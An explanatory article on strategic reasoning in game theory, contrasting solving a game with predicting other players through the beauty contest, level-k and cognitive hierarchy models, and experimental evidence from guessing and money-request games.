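# Predicting other players versus solving the problem: strategic reasoning and its limits against similar reasoners

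## What is the difference between solving a problem and predicting another player?

Strategic reasoning means working out what other people will decide in order to decide well oneself. Economists, psychologists and philosophers study it using game theory, the mathematics of situations in which the result of each person's choice depends on what the others choose. Examples include chess, poker, auctions, elections and wage negotiations. A person can approach any of these in two ways. A *problem solver* reasons from the rules and payoffs to an answer, without asking how the other people will decide. A *strategic reasoner* predicts what the others will do by modelling how they decide, then chooses the best response to that prediction. Both often make the same move. When they don't, a problem solver who has found the correct solution can still lose to a strategic reasoner who predicts correctly.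 A few games small enough to calculate by hand show how this happens.

### Games, payoffs and equilibrium

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* defines a game as consisting of two or more players, a set of strategies for each player and a payoff function for each player. A payoff is a number, sometimes an amount of money, that represents how much a player values an outcome.

Matching pennies is about the smallest game worth looking at. Ann and Bob each secretly turn a penny to heads or tails, then both show their coins. If the coins match, Ann wins Bob's penny. If they differ, Bob wins Ann's. Ann's payoff comes first in each cell:

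| | Bob shows heads | Bob shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| Ann shows heads | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Ann shows tails | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

This is a *zero-sum game* because the two numbers in every cell add up to zero, so whatever one player gains, the other loses. Rock-paper-scissors is another zero-sum game. Two players show a hand sign at the same time. Rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper, paper beats rock, and identical signs tie. A win counts 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0.

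What Ann should do depends on her *belief*, meaning the probabilities she gives to Bob's possible choices. If she thinks he will show heads with probability q, showing heads earns her, on average, q × 1 + (1 − q) × (−1), or 2q − 1, and showing tails earns her 1 − 2q. Heads is better whenever q is above one half. The choice with the highest expected payoff, given a belief, is the *best response* to that belief. In rock-paper-scissors, if somebody shows rock half the time and the other two signs a quarter of the time each, the best response is paper, which wins a quarter of a point per round on average. Rock breaks even, and scissors loses a quarter of a point.

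A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one per player, each of which is a best response to the others, so no player can do better by changing strategy alone. Matching pennies has no equilibrium if both players simply pick a side, because one of them would always do better by switching. It does have one in *mixed strategies*, in which players choose at random with fixed probabilities. If Bob tosses his coin fairly, q is one half and Ann earns zero on average from either heads or tails, so she can't gain by favoring one. The same is true for Bob if Ann tosses hers. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is for both players to choose each sign with probability one third. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and strategies has at least one equilibrium in mixed strategies.

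Solving the problem is not enough when a game has several equilibria. Suppose two hunters lose sight of each other, and each must either keep after a deer, which takes two people to catch, or settle for a hare, which takes one. It is an equilibrium for both to go for the deer, and also for both to go for hares. The payoffs alone do not determine which one to expect, so a hunter who wants to choose well has to form some view of the other hunter.

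Even a unique equilibrium depends on players predicting each other correctly. Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri (2012), in *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking*, suggest viewing it as an "equilibrium in beliefs", in which every player responds as well as possible to their beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are correct. Rationality in the ordinary sense means responding well to one's beliefs, but it doesn't guarantee that the beliefs are correct. When people play a game for the first time and have no experience of each other, it is unclear where correct beliefs would come from.

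### Where the unknown comes from

The formal distinction goes back to von Neumann and Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, which founded game theory in 1944. The book begins with Robinson Crusoe, alone on his island, who has to get as much satisfaction as he can from the goods he has. This is "an ordinary maximum problem". It may be hard because it has a great many variables, but the difficulty is technical. Crusoe doesn't control the weather, but he can assign probabilities to rain and drought and maximise his average result. Von Neumann and Morgenstern call the facts he works with "dead" because none of them reflects anyone else's will.

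If Crusoe joins a society where people trade, his result depends on what the others do as well as on what he does, and they choose for the same sort of reasons as he does. Each person's choice depends on what they expect the others to do. Von Neumann and Morgenstern insist that this is no longer a maximum problem, even in the most elementary cases.

Crusoe chooses the action a that maximises Σ p(s) · u(a, s), where s runs over the possible states of the world, p(s) is the probability of each and u is his payoff. A strategic reasoner maximises Σ p(b) · u(a, b), where b runs over the other player's possible choices. The arithmetic is the same once the probabilities are known, but p(b) is harder to work out. The choice b is the output of a *decision procedure*, whatever process turns the other player's information into a choice, and that information may include a model of the person trying to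 predict it. If Bob changes his mind about what Ann is like, the choice she is trying to predict may change too, whereas rain does not depend on beliefs about the person forecasting it.

A problem solver treats a game's rules and payoffs as fixed data from which an answer follows. In matching pennies, the answer is to toss the coin fairly, whether the opponent is a champion gambler or a child who always shows heads. This is safe because it loses nothing on average to anyone, but it also wins nothing on average from the child.

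The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* illustrates the difference with a traveller who must cross a river by one of three bridges. The first is safe, the second is sometimes hit by falling rocks, and the third has cobras. After watching for a while, the traveller might estimate a 10% chance of death from the rocks and 20% from the cobras. The choice is then easy, because rocks and cobras don't react to being studied. It is harder if the traveller is a fugitive and a pursuer with a gun is on the far bank, able to wait at only one bridge. She would expect him at the safe bridge, which gives him a reason to prefer the one with the rocks, but that gives her a reason to wait there instead. The pursuer can find any argument for a bridge that the fugitive can, and this reasoning has no obvious end.

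When there are many players, each can treat the others as part of the environment instead of predicting what each one will do. A farmer who sells wheat alongside thousands of others cannot move the price and need not wonder what any particular neighbour is thinking. Economists long relied on this case. Von Neumann and Morgenstern agreed that large numbers might simplify matters, but pointed out that people can combine into cartels or unions, which leaves only a few players again.

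### What a player can know about an opponent

Von Neumann and Morgenstern also held that a player cannot use statistics to predict other people the way one predicts the weather, because other people act on rational principles. This is a fair description of a fully rational opponent, but it is too strong for actual opponents, since many people have habits, which a player can predict by counting their past choices. A player may represent three distinct things about an opponent.

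*Past frequencies* are the simplest basis for prediction. If Bob has shown rock in 20 of the last 40 rounds, Ann can do well by playing paper more often for as long as the habit lasts. She doesn't need to know why he favors rock. But because she relies only on his past play, she can't predict his first move and has no warning if he stops.

*Goals and beliefs* can support a prediction without any history of play. Suppose Bob wants to win but has misremembered the rules and thinks rock beats both paper and scissors, so he believes rock can't lose. Ann, who has overheard him explaining the rules to a friend, can expect rock in the first round and play paper. She can also expect him to lose the habit when somebody corrects him, which she couldn't have learned from a tally of his earlier throws.

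*Beliefs about oneself* are a troublesome special case of an opponent's beliefs. Suppose Bob has seen Ann play paper three times in a row and expects a fourth. If Ann knows this, she should expect him to play scissors and play rock herself. She now has to treat her own past moves as evidence, and it would be a mistake to repeat a winning move without considering what Bob has inferred from it.

Psychologists call the ability to attribute beliefs, goals and reasoning to others *theory of mind*, and they call it recursive when it includes others' beliefs about oneself. People who have this ability don't always use it well. Crawford and colleagues mention in a footnote that adults must teach children to look both ways before crossing a one-way street. The children do think about the drivers, but seem to assume they will behave sensibly. Adults make a different mistake when they forget to consider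 what another driver can see. Trucks carry signs warning drivers behind that if they can't see the truck's mirrors, the trucker can't see them, although those drivers know enough optics to work this out. These examples are anecdotes, not experiments, but the mistakes are familiar.

### The beauty contest and two-thirds of the average

The best-known illustration of people predicting each other comes from the economist John Maynard Keynes, in *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936). He described newspaper competitions in which readers had to pick the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs, and the prize went to the reader whose choice came closest to the average preferences of all the entrants. Picking the faces most people like best is a better strategy than picking one's own favourites, but the other entrants have thought of that too, so a competitor tries to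 anticipate "what average opinion expects the average opinion to be". Keynes called this the third degree and believed that some people practised the fourth, the fifth and higher ones. The number of nested steps of "I think that you think" that a player carries out is now called *depth of reasoning*.

Keynes was writing about the stock market. Suppose a share sells for 25 and an investor is convinced that its future earnings justify a price of 30. Keynes thought it would not be sensible to buy if the investor also believed that the market would value the share at 20 in three months. He called forecasting an asset's earnings over its whole life "enterprise" and forecasting the psychology of the market "speculation". The contrast is close to the one between problem solver and strategic reasoner. Keynes considered enterprise harder, because he thought it took more intelligence to forecast the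 distant future than to guess slightly better than the crowd how the crowd would behave. So there is no reason to assume that the player who predicts others is the cleverer one.

The photograph contest is a flawed test of reasoning because it has no single solution to compare people's entries against. Any six faces would be an equilibrium if everyone picked them. A small change in the rules gives a game that does have a single solution, "guess two-thirds of the average". Each player names a number from 0 to 100 without knowing the others' numbers. The organiser calculates two-thirds of the average, and whoever is closest to this target wins a fixed prize, split equally if there is a tie.

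The only equilibrium is for everybody to name 0. Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, gives a short proof. Suppose that in some equilibrium somebody sometimes names a number above 0, and let k be the highest number anyone names. The average cannot be higher than k, so two-thirds of the average is below k, and a player who names k would improve their chances by naming a smaller number. This contradicts the assumption of equilibrium, in which everyone already responds as well as possible.

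A player can also reach 0 in steps. The average can't exceed 100, so the target can't exceed 66.7, and a guess above that is never better than 66.7 itself. If all the players see this, the average can't exceed 66.7 either, and the target can't exceed 44.4. Repeating the argument lowers the limit to 29.6, then 19.8, and on towards 0. The cut to 66.7 requires only understanding the rules, but each later cut requires a further assumption about the other players. The cut to 44.4 requires believing that they understand the rules, the cut to 29.6 requires believing that they expect this of each other, and so on.

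Now suppose a large group plays and the average comes out at 30. The target is 20. A problem solver who has proved that the answer is 0 misses by 20. A strategic reasoner who expected an average of about 30 writes down 20 and wins. The problem solver doesn't even come second: anyone who named a number between 0 and 40 was closer, including people who wrote 33 on a hunch. (Strictly speaking, each guess also moves the average a little. If the other 16 players in a group of 17 average 30, the guess that hits the target exactly is 19.6. In a crowd of thousands the correction is too small to notice.)

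Real groups behave much like this invented one. Nagel ran four sessions of the two-thirds game, each with 15 to 18 people. In the opening round the average was 36.73, the best choice was about 25 and nobody chose 0. *Essays in Bounded Rationality and Strategic Interaction* (Øvlisen, 2009) includes a much larger study, conducted with the economist Jean-Robert Tyran, with 19,196 players recruited through the Danish newspaper *Politiken*. The average guess was 32.41, which put the target at 21.61, and four people who chose 21.6 shared the prize of 5,000 kroner. About 2% of the players, nearly 400 people, chose 0 and missed the target by more than 21 points.

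Zero is still a correct solution. It is the best response to the belief that everyone else will name 0, but that belief was false. A player can prove that 0 is the equilibrium, realize that most other players won't have done so, and write down 22. Economists describe such people with level-k models, in which players try to reason one step further than they think the others will.

Nagel's groups played four rounds and saw the results after each, so from the second round on they could respond to past behaviour instead of imagining what others would do. Guesses fell steadily, but in the fourth round of the two-thirds sessions only one player guessed below 1, and 0 was still not the best reply to the others' guesses.

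### When prediction makes no difference

In some games a player doesn't need to predict what the others will do, because one strategy is a best response whatever they choose. This is called a *dominant strategy*. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or to defect. If both cooperate they get 2 each, and if both defect they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Defecting therefore earns exactly 1 more than cooperating, whether the other player cooperates (3 instead of 2) or defects (1 instead of 0). It remains the better choice whatever probabilities a player assigns to the other's choice, so a strategic reasoner who has studied the opponent makes the same choice as a problem solver who has only read the payoffs.

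The guessing game is like this when it has only two players, because the lower number always wins. If the guesses are 10 and 40, the average is 25, and two-thirds of that is 16.7, which is closer to 10. The average of two guesses is the midpoint between them, so two-thirds of it is always closer to the lower guess. A player who names 0 therefore cannot lose, and at worst ties with another player who also names 0. Game theorists call such a strategy *weakly* dominant because it never does worse than the alternatives and sometimes does better.

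Øvlisen and Tyran used this to remove prediction from the game. They invited the newspaper's players back, paired 1,520 of them with a computer, and told them in advance that it would draw a number from 0 to 100 at random. The players still had to think about two-thirds of an average, and the instructions were kept as close as possible to the original ones. But there was no crowd to predict, so anyone who named a number other than 0 had made a mistake about the problem itself.

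## How do level-k models describe staying one step ahead?

Someone reasoning strategically in a group has to predict guesses that are based on other predictions. Level-k models give this reasoning a starting point. The economists Dale Stahl and Paul Wilson introduced them in papers from 1994 and 1995, and Nagel developed her own version for the guessing games.

### Counting up from level 0

Level-k models start with a *level-0* player, who chooses without thinking about anyone else. In most versions, this player picks at random, with every option equally likely. A *level-1* player believes that everybody else is at level 0 and best-responds to that belief. A level-2 player best-responds to the belief that everybody else is at level 1, and in general a *level-k* player best-responds to the belief that everybody else is at level k − 1.

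In the two-thirds game, a level-1 player expects the others to pick random numbers between 0 and 100, which average 50, and so names two-thirds of 50, or 33.3. A level-2 player expects 33.3 and names 22.2, and a level-3 player expects 22.2 and names 14.8. The guess at level k is 50 × (2/3)^k, which approaches 0 as k increases but never reaches it.

Players above level 0 respond sensibly to their beliefs, but each wrongly assumes that everyone else reasons exactly one step less. Crawford and colleagues add that the model works even if nobody is at level 0. A level-1 player only has to imagine level-0 players, and a level-2 player has to imagine someone imagining them. Estimates that properly account for errors usually put few or no real people at level 0.

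Nagel checked whether first-round guesses bunched around these numbers. In the two-thirds sessions, she counted guesses from 30 to 37 as level 1 and guesses from 20 to 25 as level 2. Nearly half the guesses fell in these two bands, and few fell between them. No more than 10% were at level 3 or beyond. About a quarter of the players guessed in the level-2 band, which included the best choice, about 25.

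A player can also reach 22.2 by ruling out guesses above 66.7 as pointless, treating the remaining guesses as random with an average of 33.3, and naming two-thirds of that. Nagel also ran sessions in which the target was four-thirds of the average. The two explanations differ in that game because no number is pointless, so there is nothing to rule out. A level-k player who starts from 50 would still name 66.7 or 88.9, and guesses did bunch around those numbers.

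She then counted steps in the later rounds, starting from the previous round's average instead of 50. Two steps remained the most common depth. In the two-thirds sessions, 31% of guesses in the second round, 46% in the third and 48% in the fourth were about two steps below the last average. Guesses fell from round to round mostly because the starting point fell, with little sign that people were thinking more deeply.

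### A crowd of mixed levels

In the basic level-k model, a player makes the odd assumption that everyone else is exactly one level below them. *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games* (Camerer, Ho and Chong, 2004) introduced the *cognitive hierarchy* model, in which a level-k player instead best-responds to a mixture of all the lower levels.

The model needs a share f(k) of players at each level. Camerer and colleagues argue that every further step strains working memory, so the ratio f(k)/f(k − 1) should shrink as k rises. If it shrinks in proportion to 1/k, the shares follow a Poisson distribution, which has a single parameter, the average number of steps τ:

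f(k) = e^(−τ) · τ^k / k!

A level-k player knows the relative sizes of the groups below but doesn't realize that anyone else is at level k or higher. The player's belief about the share of others at level h is therefore f cut off below k and scaled up to add to 1:

gₖ(h) = f(h) / (f(0) + f(1) + … + f(k − 1)), for each h below k

Suppose τ is 1.5. Then 22% of players are at level 0, 33% at level 1 and 25% at level 2. A level-2 player considers only levels 0 and 1 and rescales their shares to 40% and 60%. This player expects an average of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3, or 40, and names two-thirds of that, 26.7. A level-3 player gives levels 0, 1 and 2 weights of about 28%, 41% and 31%, expects an average of 35.9 and names 23.9.

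| Level | Share of players | Guess in the level-k model | Guess in the cognitive hierarchy model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | 50 on average | 50 on average |
| 1 | 33% | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 25% | 22.2 | 26.7 |
| 3 | 13% | 14.8 | 23.9 |
| 4 | 5% | 9.9 | 22.8 |
| 5 | 1% | 6.6 | 22.5 |

A large crowd that follows the cognitive hierarchy model with these shares averages about 33.5, so the target is about 22.3. The Danish newspaper players came close to both figures. A newcomer to this crowd who reasons four steps in the level-k way would guess 9.9 and miss the target by more than 12, while a level-1 player would guess 33.3 and miss by only 11. To win, a player has to reason one step beyond what the crowd actually does, so a deeper thinker who overestimates the crowd can lose to a shallower one.

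In the cognitive hierarchy model, thinkers' beliefs get closer to the truth as k rises, because they leave out fewer people. Their guesses settle near the target instead of overshooting it as they do in the level-k model, where beliefs at high levels get further from the truth.

Camerer and colleagues estimated τ for 24 data sets from guessing games. The estimates had a mean of 1.61 and a median of 1.30. The estimate was 1.0 for chief executives, 1.1 for a group of 80-year-olds, 1.6 for American high-school students, 2.8 for portfolio managers and 3.7 for game theorists. These numbers mix ability with expectations, because game theorists who expect to meet other game theorists have good reason to guess low. The median of 60 estimates from other kinds of games was 1.55, so Camerer and colleagues suggest 1.5 as a reasonable value for a game nobody has tried yet.

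The model also makes a prediction in some games where equilibrium allows more than one outcome. In the earlier example of the two hunters, suppose a successful deer hunt is worth 1 to each hunter, a failed one 0, and a hare some amount x in between. A level-1 hunter thinks the other is equally likely to hunt deer or hare, so hunting deer is worth one half on average, and the hunter chooses it if x is less than one half. Hunters at all higher levels then do the same. If there are three hunters and all are needed to catch the deer, a level-1 hunter gives only a one-in-four chance that both others will join, so x has to be below one quarter. Experiments have found that larger groups do end up more often in the safe but poorer outcome.

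The model fails badly in some other games. In the two-player guessing game, where 0 is a weakly dominant choice, it predicts that everyone above level 0 will choose 0. With τ at 1.5, that would be 78% of players, but the real share is far smaller. Students at Pasadena City College averaged 54 in this game, and the best estimate of τ for them was zero. The model also did poorly in three of Stahl and Wilson's games, where people often chose an equilibrium strategy that no number of reasoning steps leads to.

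### Following one person through many games

A single guess is weak evidence of how someone reached it, since a person can name 22 on a hunch. Stahl and Wilson had each participant play 10 or 12 different games, with three options per player and no feedback. According to Crawford and colleagues, the 1994 analysis assigned 35 of 40 people to a type with at least 90% probability: 18 to level 2, 8 to level 1 and 9 to equilibrium. For new data in 1995, Stahl and Wilson added a "worldly" type, who best-responds to a mixture of level-1 and equilibrium players. This time they could assign 38 of 40 people, but 17 were worldly and only one was at level 2. Crawford and colleagues suspect that the worldly type overfits, because its definition uses numbers estimated from the same data. Either way, the number of people assigned to each type depends heavily on which types the researchers include.

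Miguel Costa-Gomes and Vincent Crawford designed an experiment in 2006 that made accidental matches much less likely. Each participant played 16 two-person guessing games, again without feedback, in which each player had their own target and range of permitted numbers. In an example game, the first player may name any number from 300 to 500 and wants to be close to 0.7 times the second player's number. The second player may name any number from 100 to 900 and wants to be close to 1.5 times the first player's number.

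At level 1, each player expects the other to name the midpoint of their range. The first player expects 500 and names 0.7 × 500, or 350, and the second expects 400 and names 1.5 × 400, or 600. At level 2, each responds to the other's level-1 guess, so the first player names 0.7 × 600, or 420, and the second names 1.5 × 350, or 525. The equilibrium is 500 and 750, and reaching it takes 22 rounds of eliminating inferior guesses. These games also distinguish level-k players from people who eliminate a few of the other player's bad options and treat the rest as random. The second player can't eliminate any of the first player's numbers in the first round, so someone who reasons by one round of elimination still expects 400 and names 600, while a level-2 player names 525.

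Of the 88 participants in the main treatments, 43 matched a single rule to within half a unit in at least 7 of the 16 games. Twenty were at level 1, twelve at level 2 and three at level 3, and eight were equilibrium players. Participants had hundreds of numbers to choose from, so these matches are unlikely to be luck. The other half of the sample was much less clear, and Costa-Gomes and Crawford left 33 people unclassified, mostly because their guesses had no visible pattern.

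They also looked for rules they might have missed. They treated each participant's 16 guesses as a possible rule and searched for groups of people who resembled one another more than they resembled any rule on the list. Missing rules turned out to account for only 1 or 2% of the participants. Few if any people best-responded to the choices that others really made, so most of those with a recognizable rule were one step ahead of an imagined opponent. (Two of the three authors of the survey by Crawford and colleagues, which draws these conclusions, ran the experiment themselves.)

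In a level-k model, a player's choice follows from their belief about the opponent, but a later experiment found that it often doesn't. Costa-Gomes and Georg Weizsäcker (2008) asked people to choose in 14 games and to state their beliefs about the opponent. Most of the stated beliefs were close to those of a level-2 player, who expects a level-1 opponent, but most of the choices were those of a level-1 player, who expects the opponent to choose at random.

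### The 11–20 money request game

*The 11–20 Money Request Game* (Arad and Rubinstein, 2012) presents a game designed to be so simple that level-k reasoning would come naturally. Two players each request a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20 and receive the amount they request. A player who requests exactly one shekel less than the other gets a bonus of 20 shekels.

The obvious request is 20, the largest sum available for certain, so a level-0 player asks for 20. A level-1 player asks for 19, a level-2 player for 18 and a level-3 player for 17. If a level-0 player picked at random instead, 19 would still be the best response.

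There is no equilibrium in which both players choose a number with certainty, but there is one in mixed strategies. A request of 20 always earns 20. A request of 19 earns 19 plus 20 times the probability that the other player asks for 20, so it does equally well if that probability is 5%. Similarly, 18 earns 20 on average if the other player asks for 19 with probability 10%. The same calculation continues down to 15, which is chosen with the remaining 25% probability.

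Arad and Rubinstein gave the game to 108 economics students at Tel Aviv University who had not studied game theory. The last column shows what each request would earn on average against these students.

| Request | Level | Equilibrium | Students | Average earnings in shekels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 5% | 6% | 20.0 |
| 19 | 1 | 10% | 12% | 20.2 |
| 18 | 2 | 15% | 30% | 20.4 |
| 17 | 3 | 20% | 32% | 23.0 |
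| 16 | 4 | 25% | 6% | 22.4 |
| 15 | 5 | 25% | 1% | 16.2 |
| 11 to 14 | 6 to 9 | 0% | 13% | 14.2 or less |

About three-quarters of the students asked for 17, 18 or 19, compared with 45% in equilibrium. Only 7% asked for 15 or 16, whereas in equilibrium half would. The best request was 17, and a student who went two steps further, to 15, would have earned less than one who didn't try for the bonus at all.

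Afterwards the students wrote down their reasons. Most of those who had asked for 17, 18 or 19 described counting down from 20. Only one described a fourth step. Students who asked for less than 16 often said they had guessed, and none described five or more steps. Their explanations support the level-k reading better than the numbers alone, although people may make their reasoning sound more orderly when they explain it later. Arad and Rubinstein found no support in the explanations for the cognitive hierarchy model, but a student who wrote that most others would ask for 19 may also have expected a few to ask for 20 without mentioning them.

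In a second version, a player who asks for 20 also wins the bonus if the other asks for 11. This makes 20 slightly more attractive and leaves the equilibrium unchanged. Yet 47% of the 72 students in this version asked for 19, up from 12% in the first, which made 18 the best request, worth about 27 shekels on average. The students who chose 19 seem to have expected more people to stay at 20. So the best number of steps to reason ahead depends on what the other players choose, even when the reasoning at each step is the same. Whether a person's level is a stable trait is a separate question.

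Each step down also costs a shekel in the original game, which might explain why people stop. Arad and Rubinstein tested this with a third version in which every number below 20 guarantees 17 shekels. The 53 students who played it went no deeper, with 40% choosing 19, 21% choosing 18 and 9% choosing 17.

Lindner and Sutter, in *Level-k reasoning and time pressure in the 11-20 money request game*, also found shallow reasoning, which persisted when people played repeatedly. Under time pressure, choices moved closer to the equilibrium, "perhaps coincidentally" in their words. Hurried people are unlikely to be better at calculating a mixed strategy, so a distribution of choices that looks like equilibrium doesn't show that anyone reasoned their way to it.

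### Why rationality alone predicts so little

Level-k models make a strong assumption about what players believe. A more cautious approach assumes only that players are rational, that they know this about each other, that they know that they know it, and so on. Douglas Bernheim and David Pearce worked out the consequences in 1984. A strategy is *rationalizable* if a player can defend it by a chain of beliefs in which everyone, at every step, best-responds to what they expect others to do.

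In matching pennies, this rules out neither heads nor tails. Ann can show heads because she expects Bob to show heads. She can believe he will do so because he expects tails from her, and he can expect that if he thinks she expects tails from him. He might show tails because he expects heads from her, which returns to the start of the chain. Both players are rational at every step, and a similar chain would justify tails.

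In the 11–20 game, each number from 11 to 19 is the best response to the number above it, and 20 is the best response to 11. Every request is therefore rationalizable, including those that almost nobody makes. In the two-thirds game, by contrast, repeated elimination leaves only 0, which is a precise but inaccurate prediction of what people choose.

Crawford and colleagues discuss an intermediate version that stops after k rounds. In two-player games, it allows any choice that survives k rounds of eliminating options that are always worse than some alternative. Level-k players always make such a choice, though they don't do any elimination themselves. The level-k model also assigns each player a particular belief, which leads to a particular choice. These beliefs ultimately come from level 0.

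### Who decides what level 0 does?

Researchers choose how level-0 players behave, and every other prediction depends on that choice. In the two-thirds game, a player who names 22 is at level 2 if level 0 averages 50. The same player is at level 1 if level 0 averages 33, and at level 3 if it averages 74.

Decent evidence supports a random level 0 in games with plain numbers. The exact matches in Costa-Gomes and Crawford's experiment would have been very unlikely if people had started anywhere else. Konrad Burchardi and Stefan Penczynski looked at the starting point more directly by having teams of two discuss Nagel's game in writing. Crawford and colleagues report that more than half of the participants reasoned from some kind of level 0, and that most of those started from random choice. But their starting points varied, whereas the usual model assumes that everyone starts from the same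 one.

The difficulty is greater when the options have labels. Ariel Rubinstein, Amos Tversky and Dana Heller studied a hide-and-seek game in which one player hides a prize in one of four boxes, marked A, B, A and A in that order, and the other may open one box. In equilibrium both choose at random, and the seeker wins 25% of the time. In one experiment, 40% of hiders chose the third box, the "central A", and 45% of seekers looked there. Seekers could expect to win 32% of the time, so hiders did worse than if they had chosen at random, and it isn't obvious why they chose as they did.

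A random level 0 can't explain this, because a level-1 player would then have no reason to prefer any box. Crawford and Iriberri (2007), in *Fatal Attraction*, assumed instead that level-0 players favor the boxes that stand out, whether they are hiding or seeking. They took these to be B, because of its label, and the two boxes at the ends. Their best estimate had each end box attracting level-0 players more than B did, and it gave the following choices, with players picking at random when two or three boxes are equally good:

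| Level | Share of players | Hiders choose | Seekers choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | central A | an end A |
| 2 | 32% | B or central A | central A |
| 3 | 24% | B or an end A | B or central A |
| 4 | 25% | an end A | B or an end A |

All level-1 hiders and half of level-2 hiders use the central A, so the model predicts that 35% of hiders choose it. All level-2 seekers and half of level-3 seekers look there, which gives 44% of seekers. In pooled data from six versions of the experiment, the observed figures were 37% and 46%. The model also reproduces the finding that seekers choose the central A more often than hiders do, while assuming that the two groups differ only in their goals.

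This fit is impressive, but the model fits slightly better if level-0 players avoid the boxes that stand out instead of favoring them. The estimated share of players at level 2 then drops from 32% to 9%. We can't tell from the choices alone which account is right, though the two differ greatly on how deeply people think. Arad and Rubinstein are also suspicious of a model that needs half the population at levels 3 and 4. They cite Penczynski's work on the arguments people gave in the same game, in which few people went beyond two steps and there was no common starting point.

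Crawford and Iriberri had anticipated the charge of overfitting. They estimated each rival model on one of the six datasets and used it to predict the other five. Their preferred version predicted better than every alternative except one, which allowed level-0 hiders and seekers to respond differently to the labels. They find it implausible that a level-0 player would avoid whatever stands out, since such a player is supposed to react only to the labels.

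Wolff (2017), in *Elicited Salience and Salience-Based Level-k*, ran nine experiments to measure whether the end boxes do stand out. In one, 405 students simply clicked on a box of their choice, and 38% chose B, 35% the central A, 21% the first box and 6% the last. Other participants rated how conspicuous the boxes were or guessed what others had clicked on, in some cases after hearing about the hide-and-seek game or playing it. B came first in every experiment, and the last box was never clearly more conspicuous than the central A.

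This contradicts the first step of the explanation. If the last box attracts the least attention, a level-1 hider should hide there rather than at the central A. When Wolff put the measured patterns into the model, its mean squared error was at least 25 times as large as with Crawford and Iriberri's assumption, and not much below that of the equilibrium. Measurements from one country might not apply to players in another, so Wolff also tried the model on hide-and-seek data that he and Timo Heinrich had collected, but the fit was again poor.

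Shaun Hargreaves Heap, David Rojo Arjona and Robert Sugden (2014) raised a different objection. They had the same people play three games with the same labels: hide-and-seek, a coordination game in which both players win by choosing the same option, and a discoordination game in which both win by choosing different ones. They argued that if level 0 responds only to labels, it should be the same in all three games. Most people chose the odd one out in the coordination game, which would mean that level-0 players favor it, but people chose it less often in the other games than the model would then predict.

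Crawford (2018), in *"Fatal Attraction" and Level-k Thinking in Games with Non-neutral Frames*, replied that this test relies on too literal a reading of level 0's naivety. Even people who don't think through an opponent's incentives can tell a game of matching from a game of hiding. In coordination games, people also often ask which rule would work best if everybody followed it, which is different from best-responding level by level. Crawford also pointed out that critics have yet to explain why seekers choose the central A more often than hiders do. Equilibrium-based models can produce that difference only by assuming another, unexplained difference between the two roles.

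The reply is reasonable for coordination games, but it doesn't address Wolff's measurements, which concern the boxes in hide-and-seek itself. Wolff's earlier paper, *On the Salience-Based Level-k Model*, let players who are indifferent between several boxes take the most conspicuous one. With this change, the model fitted the hide-and-seek data well using measured salience. The same change failed in a discoordination game, even when each player could have a different level 0. Crawford doubts that a general theory of what stands out is possible. If he is right, anyone who applies a level-k model to a new game with labels has to choose the level-0 behaviour by judgement or measure it first.

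## Do people who can solve the problem also predict other players well?

Level-k models treat a player who names 33 in the two-thirds game as someone who understands the game and is wrong only about the other players. But someone who misunderstood the game might also name 33, so we can't tell from the number alone which mistake a player made. To measure understanding of the game separately from the ability to predict other players, experimenters have removed the opponent or substituted one whose choices the player already knows or could work out.

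### A game that needs no prediction

When two people play the two-thirds game for a fixed prize, a player who chooses 0 can't lose, so there is no need to predict what the opponent will do. *The two-person beauty contest* (Grosskopf and Nagel, 2008) introduced this version. In *Rational Reasoning or Adaptive Behavior?* (Grosskopf and Nagel, 2007), 132 first-year students in Barcelona played it. Only 13 of them, about 10%, chose 0 in the first round, and 28 chose a number above 50. Researchers who played the game at economics conferences also tended to choose numbers above 0.

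The students in pairs seem to have played as if they were in a crowd. Another 36 students started in groups of 18, and their first guesses did not differ significantly from those of the pairs, although these samples were small. Grosskopf and Nagel think that people begin with a number that stands out and respond to it, without checking whether some choice is safe whatever the other player does. A player who begins with 50 guesses 33.3, which beats 50 but loses to any lower guess. This player also overlooks how much their own guess moves the average. If the guesses are 50 and 33.3, the average is 41.7 and the target is 27.8.

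Grosskopf and Nagel conclude from this result that most people who guess high in the many-player game haven't found the solution. A player who guesses 33 in that game may have worked out that 0 is the equilibrium but doubted that the others would. If that were the usual reason, most students would have guessed 0 against a single opponent, where such doubts make no difference.

This is convincing for inexperienced students, but less so for people in general. Antoni Bosch-Domènech and colleagues (2002) analysed comments from newspaper readers who had played the many-player game. Almost half of the readers who commented argued that 0 was the equilibrium, and 80% of them chose a higher number because they expected others to do so. Readers who explain their guess have probably thought about it more than most.

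The Barcelona students played ten rounds with the same partner. By the last round, 74% of those who saw their partner's number each time were choosing 0, compared with 26% of those who learned only whether they had won and 25% of those who learned nothing. Some of the students who chose 0 had copied their partner. In one pair, a player explained that the lower number always wins and that 0 is the lowest possible. The other player also chose 0 in the last round, but only to see whether it would work for them too, since their partner kept winning with it.

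Students who moved from pairs to a large group raised their guesses, as they should if they understood that 0 can't lose against one person but can lose in a group. However, students who played in the opposite order also raised their guesses when they moved to pairs, where a higher number can't help. Grosskopf and Nagel therefore think that starting any new game pushes guesses up. A minority behaved as if they understood the difference. Eight of 34 students moved from 0 in the pair to a higher number in the group, and six of 36 moved from a higher number in the group to 0 in the pair.

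### Playing both sides

An experiment at the Technical University of Berlin removed the opponent. In the *one-player guessing game*, a person names two numbers from 0 to 100, and each number earns more the closer it is to two-thirds of the average of both. A fixed prize for the closer number would make the task trivial, because the person would always win it.

If the numbers are x and y, the target is (x + y)/3. The first number misses it by |2x − y|/3 and the second by |2y − x|/3. Both misses are zero only if each number is half of the other, which is possible only when both are 0. A person who names 30 twice has a target of 20 and misses by 10 each time.

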